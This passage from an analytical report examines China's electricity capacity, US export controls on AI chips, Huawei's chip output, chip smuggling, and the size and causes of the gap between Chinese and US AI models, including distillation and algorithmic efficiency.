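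Demand from other users is also growing fastest in the regions that are supposed to have power to spare. *前三季度全国电力消费单出炉* (林, 2026) reports that electricity use rose 5.6 percent in western China in the first nine months of 2026, against 4.1 percent in the east. It rose 8.3 percent in Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang, two of the biggest exporters of electricity to other provinces. New factories there leave less power for data centers or for transmission to the east.

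A national surplus doesn't guarantee enough power in every province. The council expected tight supply in parts of the southwest, center and east during the summer of 2026, though it thought trade between provinces could cover most of the shortfall. Provinces trade about a fifth of the electricity China uses. But CREA complains that provincial interests still drive decisions about new plants, and it wants stronger national coordination. A province that builds a coal plant for its own security may leave it idle while a neighbor builds another.

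These problems matter less because AI doesn't need a large share of China's electricity. It needs 14 GW of new power a year, so officials can steer new data centers toward provinces with room for them.

### Prices and build times

Data centers in China's national computing hubs pay a subsidized rate of about 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour if they use domestic chips, compared with 9.1 cents for US industry. Factories on China's coast pay over 40 percent more for power than those in cheap inland provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou. If coastal power is also that much more expensive than power in the hubs, it costs about 8 cents, not far below the US industrial average. Grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents, about the same as the subsidized Chinese rate.

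Large Chinese cloud companies may pay more than any of these rates. The analysis that Ma translated puts the annual electricity bill for a 1 GW data center at 8 to 9 billion yuan. Such a site would use 8.76 TWh if it ran at full load all year, so the bill implies a price of about 13 to 14 cents per kWh. Even if cooling adds a third to the site's consumption, the price would be around 10 cents, so the subsidized rate is a poor guide to what the whole Chinese industry pays.

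China's advantage in speed is clearer. After power shortages in 2021, officials began approving large numbers of coal plants in 2022, and in 2025 the country completed 78 GW of coal capacity, the most in a decade. This suggests that many of the plants took about three years to go from permit to operation. A US developer who ordered a large gas turbine in 2025 would probably wait until 2030.

China also builds nuclear reactors faster than the world average. Between 2012 and 2021, its reactors took an average of six years to build, compared with nine worldwide, according to the American Nuclear Society's *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled in 10 years* (2026). China still took ten years to nearly double its nuclear capacity to 62.5 GW, adding an average of about 3 GW a year. Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, pointed out at a hearing in June 2026 that the United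 States had once added 80 GW of nuclear power in 14 years, or almost 6 GW a year.

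## How tightly export controls limit China's compute

China could power many more AI chips than it has. Whether it can get them depends largely on US export controls.

### Chips, machines and memory

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of AI chips that matched or outperformed Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. It tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that complied, and China imported almost $18 billion worth, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The United States began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports.

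On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20. McGuire writes that the decision came partly from concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia. On January 15, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for such chips and began judging each application separately. The conditions include proof that US buyers have enough chips, testing by a US third party, and checks on who will use the chips, including remote users, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

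The new policy doesn't seem to have led to many sales. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. Either government can block a sale. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". If he is right, Beijing could quickly start allowing purchases. An H200 is rated to calculate as fast as an H100, so the three million H200s in McGuire's calculation would add 3 million H100e, more than three times what Huawei will make this year.

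The controls on chipmaking machines have been more stable. In October 2023 the United States controlled more types of machine and extended the license requirement to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix now rely on annual licenses for shipments of chipmaking tools. Without the best machines, China's SMIC fits half as many transistors into a square millimeter as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips.

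Since December 2024, the controls have also covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold on its own. The H200 contains a type of HBM that no one may sell to China separately, so a license to export the chip there also lets China get that memory.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent US chips that it wasn't allowed to buy, as long as the chips were outside China. Some companies may also have bought chips abroad. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden presidency. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported suspicions that Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that sales to companies with a Chinese parent still needed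 a license. A spokesperson said this had been the rule since 2023.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, targets rented computing power. It requires a license to ship advanced AI chips to any data center in the world that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires a license for all shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling, but exempts US-owned buyers if the exporter reports the sale.

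Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains what counts as significant. BIS rates a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its rating is about 15,800. The threshold is a total rating of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. If several data centers work together as one, BIS counts them as a single site.

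A Chinese developer that wanted 50,000 H100e without triggering the rule would have to spread the chips over at least 66 data centers and couldn't link them into one training cluster. Serving users is easier to split across small sites. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, and a landlord may find it hard to tell whether a tenant's chips are ranking videos or training a language model.

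BIS enforces its rules mainly through its control over future chip shipments. Data centers that already serve large Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much less so for one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster also calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that Washington can't know how China uses compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. The new rule requires them to do so, and to check for indirect Chinese ownership.

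Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, as BIS (2026) acknowledged. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the threshold.

Congress may make the controls harder to reverse. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which targets the same rentals, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl. In early December 2026, lawmakers were also considering stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026). Washington has allowed, restricted and again allowed sales of the H20 within about two years, so a law would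 make it easier for companies in both countries to plan.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030*, Epoch AI estimates how many it can build by asking where the memory for each type will come from:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from stockpiles and smuggling |
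| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each will have about a seventh of the computing power, so its total output will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, it would reach only 6 percent.

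Estimates of Huawei's chip production have varied widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department expected 200,000 chips, while SemiAnalysis counted 805,000. McGuire had used 800,000 as a deliberately high assumption, but Epoch AI now treats it as the best estimate. Still, doubling or halving the number of chips hardly changes how Huawei compares with Nvidia. Even under McGuire's high assumptions for 2026, which include 2 million Huawei chips, Huawei's output would be only about 4 percent of Nvidia's.

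The US also has suppliers besides Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's in-house chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei will make all year. China has other chipmakers, such as Cambricon, but Epoch AI assumes Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the country's production. That would put China's 2026 total at around 1.1 million H100e.

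Huawei's output in 2026 depends partly on supplies it can't replace. In the last months of 2024, before the controls on memory took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory. Huawei had also obtained nearly three million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, from TSMC through a shell company. Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out this year. Huawei will then depend on what it can smuggle and on two Chinese suppliers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC.

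Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would make the equivalent of around 1 million H100s in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. The estimate is based on the number of silicon wafers used to make HBM. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to be starting 30,000 of these wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of the resulting memory at first and 65 percent later, as other Chinese chipmakers compete for it, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip.

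This forecast leaves out chips that use slower memory, although they make up half of Huawei's 2026 units. Huawei's published plans don't include more of them after this generation, but it could change those plans if high-bandwidth memory stayed scarce. Huawei also compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can move data to and from memory, and would produce about 3 percent as much of it as Nvidia in 2028.

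Memory is China's main obstacle now, but the computing power of its chips will matter more later. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which gives it almost 200 times as much total computing power. By 2028 Nvidia would have 11 times as much memory and nine times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its total would still be about 100 times Huawei's.

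Epoch AI tested the effect of smuggling by supposing that in 2028 Huawei obtained ten times as much foreign HBM as China could supply. That would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible, and would raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100e, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also supposed that China expanded its HBM production 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 million to 18 million H100e in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Reaching that output would require Huawei to increase production at least twelvefold in two years, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

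### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that about 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China made itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses a different method and finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which probably explain much of the difference.

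Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. One estimate starts with indictments and news investigations, which describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025, mostly in two cases. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed seems to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported. Epoch AI then scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators find about a quarter of smuggled chips.

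For the other estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal, by the volumes that dealers described to reporters. The first method gives about 530,000 H100e and the second about 700,000. Combined, they give a median of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected by investigators.

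Trade records provide some independent support for Epoch AI's estimate of the scale of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling on that scale, though it could have other causes.

If the median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. China then had roughly 1.9 million H100e, about 8 or 9 percent of the world's supply. Smuggling gave China about as much compute as xAI, a leading US developer, had at the time. Smuggling may grow more slowly now that US authorities have disrupted several large operations.

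None of these figures include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China can therefore use more compute in late 2026 than it owns, and the new remote-access rule could reduce the total it can use even while Huawei's production grows.

### How much power these chips need

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how little of China's electricity its AI chips can use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site runs about 81,000 H100e on 170 MW, not counting cooling. That is 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e. At the same rate, everything Huawei makes in 2026 would need:

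880,000 × 2.1 kW ≈ 1.85 GW

China added 550 GW of installed power capacity in 2025, or roughly 140 to 175 GW of effective capacity. Running all the AI chips Huawei makes in a year would take only about 1 percent of that effective capacity.

The result holds under less favorable assumptions. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a similar site that uses about 1.8 kilowatts per H100e. Horinger's next building, which will use the newer Ascend 950, should add 37,000 H100e and 135 MW, or about 3.6 kilowatts per H100e. If all of Huawei's 2026 chips needed that much, and cooling added another third, they would use about 4.3 GW, or 3 percent of the lower estimate of China's effective additions.

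Even Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 wouldn't strain China's grid. If each H100e used as much power as at Horinger, 12 million to 18 million H100e would need 25 to 38 GW, and chips made in 2030 should be more efficient than Horinger's.

China's official forecast implies that computing centers will need about 14 GW more power each year until 2030. Each year's increase could run almost 7 million H100 equivalents at 2.1 kilowatts each, over seven times Huawei's 2026 output. Even though some of that power is for cooling and ordinary computing, either China will need far more chips than Huawei can supply or the forecast is too high.

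Chinese sites also get much less computing capacity from each watt. Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center by that measure, but uses about 18 percent as much power as Colossus 2 did in June. Horinger therefore uses roughly two and a half times as much power per H100 equivalent.

### Large clusters of weaker chips

Chinese officials think the country can bear that drawback. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said in March that "electricity is our competitive advantage", according to an article carried by Magzter.

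Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the best example of this approach. SemiAnalysis reports that it connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, over five times as many as the 72 in Nvidia's GB200 rack. Each chip has about a third of the performance of Nvidia's, so the whole system is almost twice as fast as the rack. It also draws nearly four times as much power, but cheap electricity makes that affordable. Asia Business Daily puts the 910C's performance per watt at about 60 percent of the H100's.

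But connecting chips into large clusters only lets a Chinese developer pool compute for a big project. It doesn't increase the country's total. Huawei needs about three 910Cs to match one of Nvidia's chips. The 430,000 that Epoch AI expects it to make this year would fill about 1,100 CloudMatrix systems, which equal roughly 2,000 of Nvidia's GB200 racks. McGuire expects Nvidia to make almost 300,000 racks from 2025 to 2027.

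Clusters also become less efficient as they grow. In a CloudMatrix, any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei plans to ship a much larger system this year, with 8,192 chips, but can't connect that many chips this way. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Data traveling between distant chips passes through several shared links, where congestion can slow it. Good software can keep most exchanges between nearby chips, but Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well this works.

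China has already built large clusters with domestic chips. The Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou has 100,000 of them in a hall of only about 2,000 square meters, and immerses them in liquid to reduce the electricity needed for cooling. Li reports that it could handle 5 to 10 percent of China's demand for AI services if it did nothing else. At that rate, 10 to 20 such clusters, with 1 million to 2 million domestic chips in total, could meet all of China's current demand. That seems achievable for China, though demand is growing quickly.

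DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, is planning a site of about 1 GW in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, where electricity is cheap. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says the site could begin operating in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips there, according to TechNode (2026), but the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about twice that number of 950DTs in 2026. At the power per chip projected for Horinger's new building, 160,000 chips would use less than 300 MW, so DeepSeek will need many more to use the planned 1 GW.

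### Whether the controls speed up self-sufficiency

Critics of the controls argue that they will eventually backfire by forcing Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, which helps it improve. Some of this has happened. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new compute after the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, Tom's Hardware reports. Investors have also invested heavily in Chinese memory-chip makers. CXMT's share price rose nearly 500 percent on its first day of trading this summer, and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has agreed to buy $7 billion worth of its memory chips.

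The controls may also have led Chinese developers to do more with less compute. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese research shifted toward more efficient use of compute after the 2022 controls. They also counted how often developers copied the code of public language-model projects to modify it. Around major US policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for projects associated with the United States.

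This evidence shows that the changes came at the same time as the controls, but not that the controls caused them. Chinese developers had other reasons to turn to open models, including DeepSeek's success with them. Jin and colleagues also note that China's 13th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2016, had already made technological self-reliance a national priority. China would probably have built up its own chip industry without the controls, though perhaps more slowly.

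Selling more Nvidia chips to China might slow China's chip industry by taking customers from Huawei. But for now Huawei is short of memory and usable chips rather than customers, as DeepSeek's order suggests. Selling three million H200s would make sense on these grounds only if it reduced Huawei's output by more than about three years' production at the rate Epoch AI forecasts for 2028, and nobody has shown that it would.

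The objection is stronger over a longer period. Because Huawei can't get better chipmaking machines, it plans to stack two layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. China can still import most of the machines that bond the layers. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of them, earned 45 percent of its revenue from China in late 2025, up from 27 percent earlier that year.

Huawei reports that its first stacked smartphone chip has 54 percent more transistors per unit of area and uses 41 percent less power. AI chips are much harder to stack because they are larger, and a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of small phone chips work, only 12 percent of very large chips made the same way would. A stack needs two good layers, so about half of the phone stacks would work but only about 1 percent of the large ones. Huawei doesn't plan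 to use stacking in AI chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to start stacking more advanced chips.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese chips already run popular models and that developers are starting to train models on them too. Training is harder than running a model because thousands of chips must work together for weeks, and one slow machine can hold up the rest. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

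Meituan, a food-delivery company, later had more success. It says it trained a model called LongCat 2.0 on over 50,000 domestic chips without having to go back to an earlier saved version. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, but uses only about 48 billion at a time. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token of text, so with 35 trillion tokens the total is:

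6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1 × 10²⁵ operations

Meituan said its chips had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, which rules out Huawei's newest chips and suggests the older Ascend 910B or something similar. The final training run would take about 33 days on 50,000 of those. Cunningham concludes that Meituan's account is technically feasible, although the company hasn't said how long the run took or how efficiently it used the chips. The finished model performs worse than the leading models.

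DeepSeek's V4 is weaker evidence. DeepSeek adapted the model to Huawei's chips and, Reuters reported, used them for some of the training. But "training" also covers the later stages, in which a model mostly generates answers and learns from the ones that score well. Cunningham found that the 16,000 Huawei chips DeepSeek reportedly has could plausibly serve its current users and do much of the later training. The expensive first stage may still have needed Nvidia chips.

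Chinese chips are at a much larger disadvantage in training models than in serving users. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs in serving users, but eight to ten in training. When serving users, the 950DT also uses about as much electricity per token as the GB300, while the older 910C uses three times as much as the GB300. If that is right, Huawei's newest chips hardly need cheap power to compete at serving models. They need it more for training, where China's chip shortage also hurts most.

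Cunningham also estimated what it would take to train a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3. If the model were trained on as much text as LongCat, a cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could finish the main run in about 49 days, or up to 146 if the cluster often broke down. The same number of GB300s could finish it in about five days. The main run may account for only a fifth of the computing that goes into a model, since developers first run many smaller experiments. A mostly domestic program of this size would need 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year.

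Huawei should make enough chips for a few such programs, so China can train large models despite the controls. But the controls limit how many it can train, how quickly its developers can test new ideas, and how many chips are left for serving users. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to save their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

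## How far Chinese models trail, and how much of the gap is compute

By the main public measures, the best Chinese models trail the best US models by roughly two to eight months. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, which would suggest a larger gap. The gap looks small partly because the usual measures understate it. The rest of the explanation matters to the electricity question, because a power shortage would reduce US compute, and the effect on the US lead depends on how much of that lead comes from compute.

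### How analysts measure the lag

Epoch AI combines AI models' results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Epoch AI has compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Not all open-weight models are Chinese, but the strongest are, so this gap is a fair substitute for a direct measure of how far Chinese models trail.

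The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a longer gap. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put the model about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). The tests covered nine benchmarks in five areas, and the model did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 (Digital Today).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the developer published the open model's weights. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368.

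The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, or 52 days counting from October 23, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops. Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out on July 27. If no other open-weight model beat it over the next 100 days, the lag had reached 195 days just before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Estimates of six months and two months could therefore both have been right that week, depending on whether they were made before or after the release.

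A lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. The four-month lag that Epoch AI found for 2026 corresponds to 8 points on its index. Epoch AI had earlier measured the frontier advancing by 14 points a year, and at that speed 8 points would take seven months. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led Alibaba's Qwen3-Max by about 9 points. So the lag may have shortened mainly because US progress sped up, while the gap in capability hardly narrowed.

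### Why the lag is probably longer than it looks

All of these measures count from the day a company releases a model, but the company has it earlier. OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20, 2024, and released it on April 16, 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max came out that September and scored slightly below o3. Alibaba was therefore more than five months behind counting from o3's release, and more than nine counting from its announcement.

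Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so the measures understate the lag only if US companies wait longer to release theirs. They probably do, because a company in the lead has time for months of safety testing, while one that is trying to catch up has more reason to release quickly. To judge who reaches a given capability first, we need the date when each company had it internally.

Developers can also inflate some models' scores by training on questions similar to a benchmark's public ones, which raises the score more than the model's general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares eight benchmarks with private questions and nine with public ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. US developers tune their models for benchmarks too, so the difference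 of about four months reflects only how much more the open models benefit. The estimate is based on about 110 results, and the private tests may also cover different skills.

Kimi K3's results varied widely by task. On Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for text and ranked above it for front-end coding, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

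Government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts K3 "significantly below" the newest US models. K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A country could trail by three months on average but by much more in the ability that mattered most to its military.

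### Better algorithms

Even a lag of eight to ten months is short for a country with a seventh of the compute. One reason is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to match a given model would fall to about 35% of the original amount in seven months and 17% in a year. A developer seven months behind could therefore match a US model with about a third of the compute used to train it.

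That explains only part of the short lag. At sixfold yearly gains, making up for a sevenfold difference in compute would take about 13 months, and by most measures Chinese models trail by well under that. The calculation assumes that Chinese developers' methods improve as fast as those of American developers, and that the size of a country's training runs is proportional to its total compute.

The second assumption looks doubtful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which ran on Chinese chips, took about 10²⁵. LongCat is a weaker model, but a year or so of algorithmic progress could make up for a less than tenfold difference in compute for the final training run.

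Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 contain a more extreme case:

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

Moonshot came within 2.4 points of xAI using less than a hundredth of the compute. That gap was about two months of progress at the frontier's pace at the time. OpenAI scored higher than xAI with about an eighth as much compute. Epoch AI labels both US compute figures speculative, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have usually been too high. But even if Grok 4 took only a tenth of the compute listed in the table, xAI would still have used 12 times as much as Moonshot for a slightly better model.

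Chinese developers have found some of these savings themselves. On November 23 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters.

### Learning from US developers

A developer that is behind can also save compute by learning what already works. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released its own, R1, 130 days later. OpenAI hadn't published its training method, so DeepSeek had to work out how to do it, but OpenAI had shown that the approach was worth pursuing. Knowing that alone can save a rival months of failed experiments.

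Developers can learn more directly through distillation, in which they send questions to a stronger model, keep the good answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. This takes less compute than having the weaker model find those answers by trial and error. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning, which is more useful for training than the final answers because it includes the intermediate steps.

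Distillation on that scale can't replace the first stage of training. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 23 million exchanges would total 23 billion tokens, less than 0.1 percent of the 35 trillion that Meituan used to train LongCat. Distillation is useful in the later stages, where developers use a small amount of good material to teach a model to write code, use tools or solve hard problems.

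The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's poor results in hacking. This is plausible because US companies try to stop their models from helping with attacks, and a Chinese developer can't copy answers that a model refuses to give. But K3 might have done badly because Moonshot put little effort into hacking.

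Moonshot credits its own designs for K3's improvement. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) lists several, including a new procedure for adjusting the model's parameters and a more efficient way for it to keep track of long texts. 佘 argues that K3.1 Pro disproves the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation, because Moonshot improved it after US companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation.

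That is good evidence against the extreme claim, but not against the weaker claim that distillation helps. Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier. Constantin, citing Reuters, reports that the company has since begun distilling models from Google and Meta because those from OpenAI and Anthropic have become harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed its work. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, partly for the same reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If distillation contributed nothing, Moonshot would have no reason to look for new models to distill, and the safeguards would not have contributed to Z.ai's delay.

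### Rented chips and concentrated effort

Chinese developers have also had access to more compute than China owns. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips in other countries were decisive in developing Kimi K3. K3 is therefore poor evidence that Chinese developers can approach the frontier using only the chips inside China.

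National totals can also mislead because most US compute doesn't go to frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Anthropic probably had more than 1 million. These two companies, xAI, and the frontier labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, weaker models and other kinds of AI.

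If one company had held all of China's chips, it would have had only about as much compute as OpenAI. But the chips are spread across many companies. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Meituan all train their own large models, and China's chips also have to run recommendation systems and serve users.

Concentrating compute within each company probably helps more. Suppose a US developer uses four units of compute on experiments for every unit on the main training run, in line with Cunningham's estimate, while a Chinese developer that already knows which ideas work uses one. The Chinese developer then needs two units in total instead of five. If seven months of better algorithms also cut the compute needed to about a third, it could match the older US model with roughly a seventh of the US total. The figure for Chinese experiments is invented, but the example shows how a few modest savings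 could together offset a sevenfold difference in compute.

### Where compute still limits Chinese developers

Compute matters even when progress comes from better algorithms, because developers need compute to find them. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so developers have to test it in a large one too. Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent progress, still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company with more chips can test more ideas at once and in larger models.

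Serving users also takes compute, and the revenue pays for more compute. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Users also provide feedback, and Nathan Lambert suggests in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that closed developers could pull ahead in some areas by training their models directly on it. A Chinese company that publishes its model's weights gets less of this feedback, because many people run the model on their own machines.

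Yet a growing advantage in compute has so far done little to widen the lead. OpenAI's compute grew from about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. According to a summary by 4o4 AI, Lambert found it "surprising" that the best closed models hadn't drawn further ahead, given the differences in compute. He also thinks closed models are more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, so some of the benefit of the extra compute may not appear in benchmarks.

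Moonshot provides the clearest sign that compute does limit Chinese developers. The company usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with it told Reuters that it expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which the US rule on remote access could cause. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, would then arrive around the middle of 2027.

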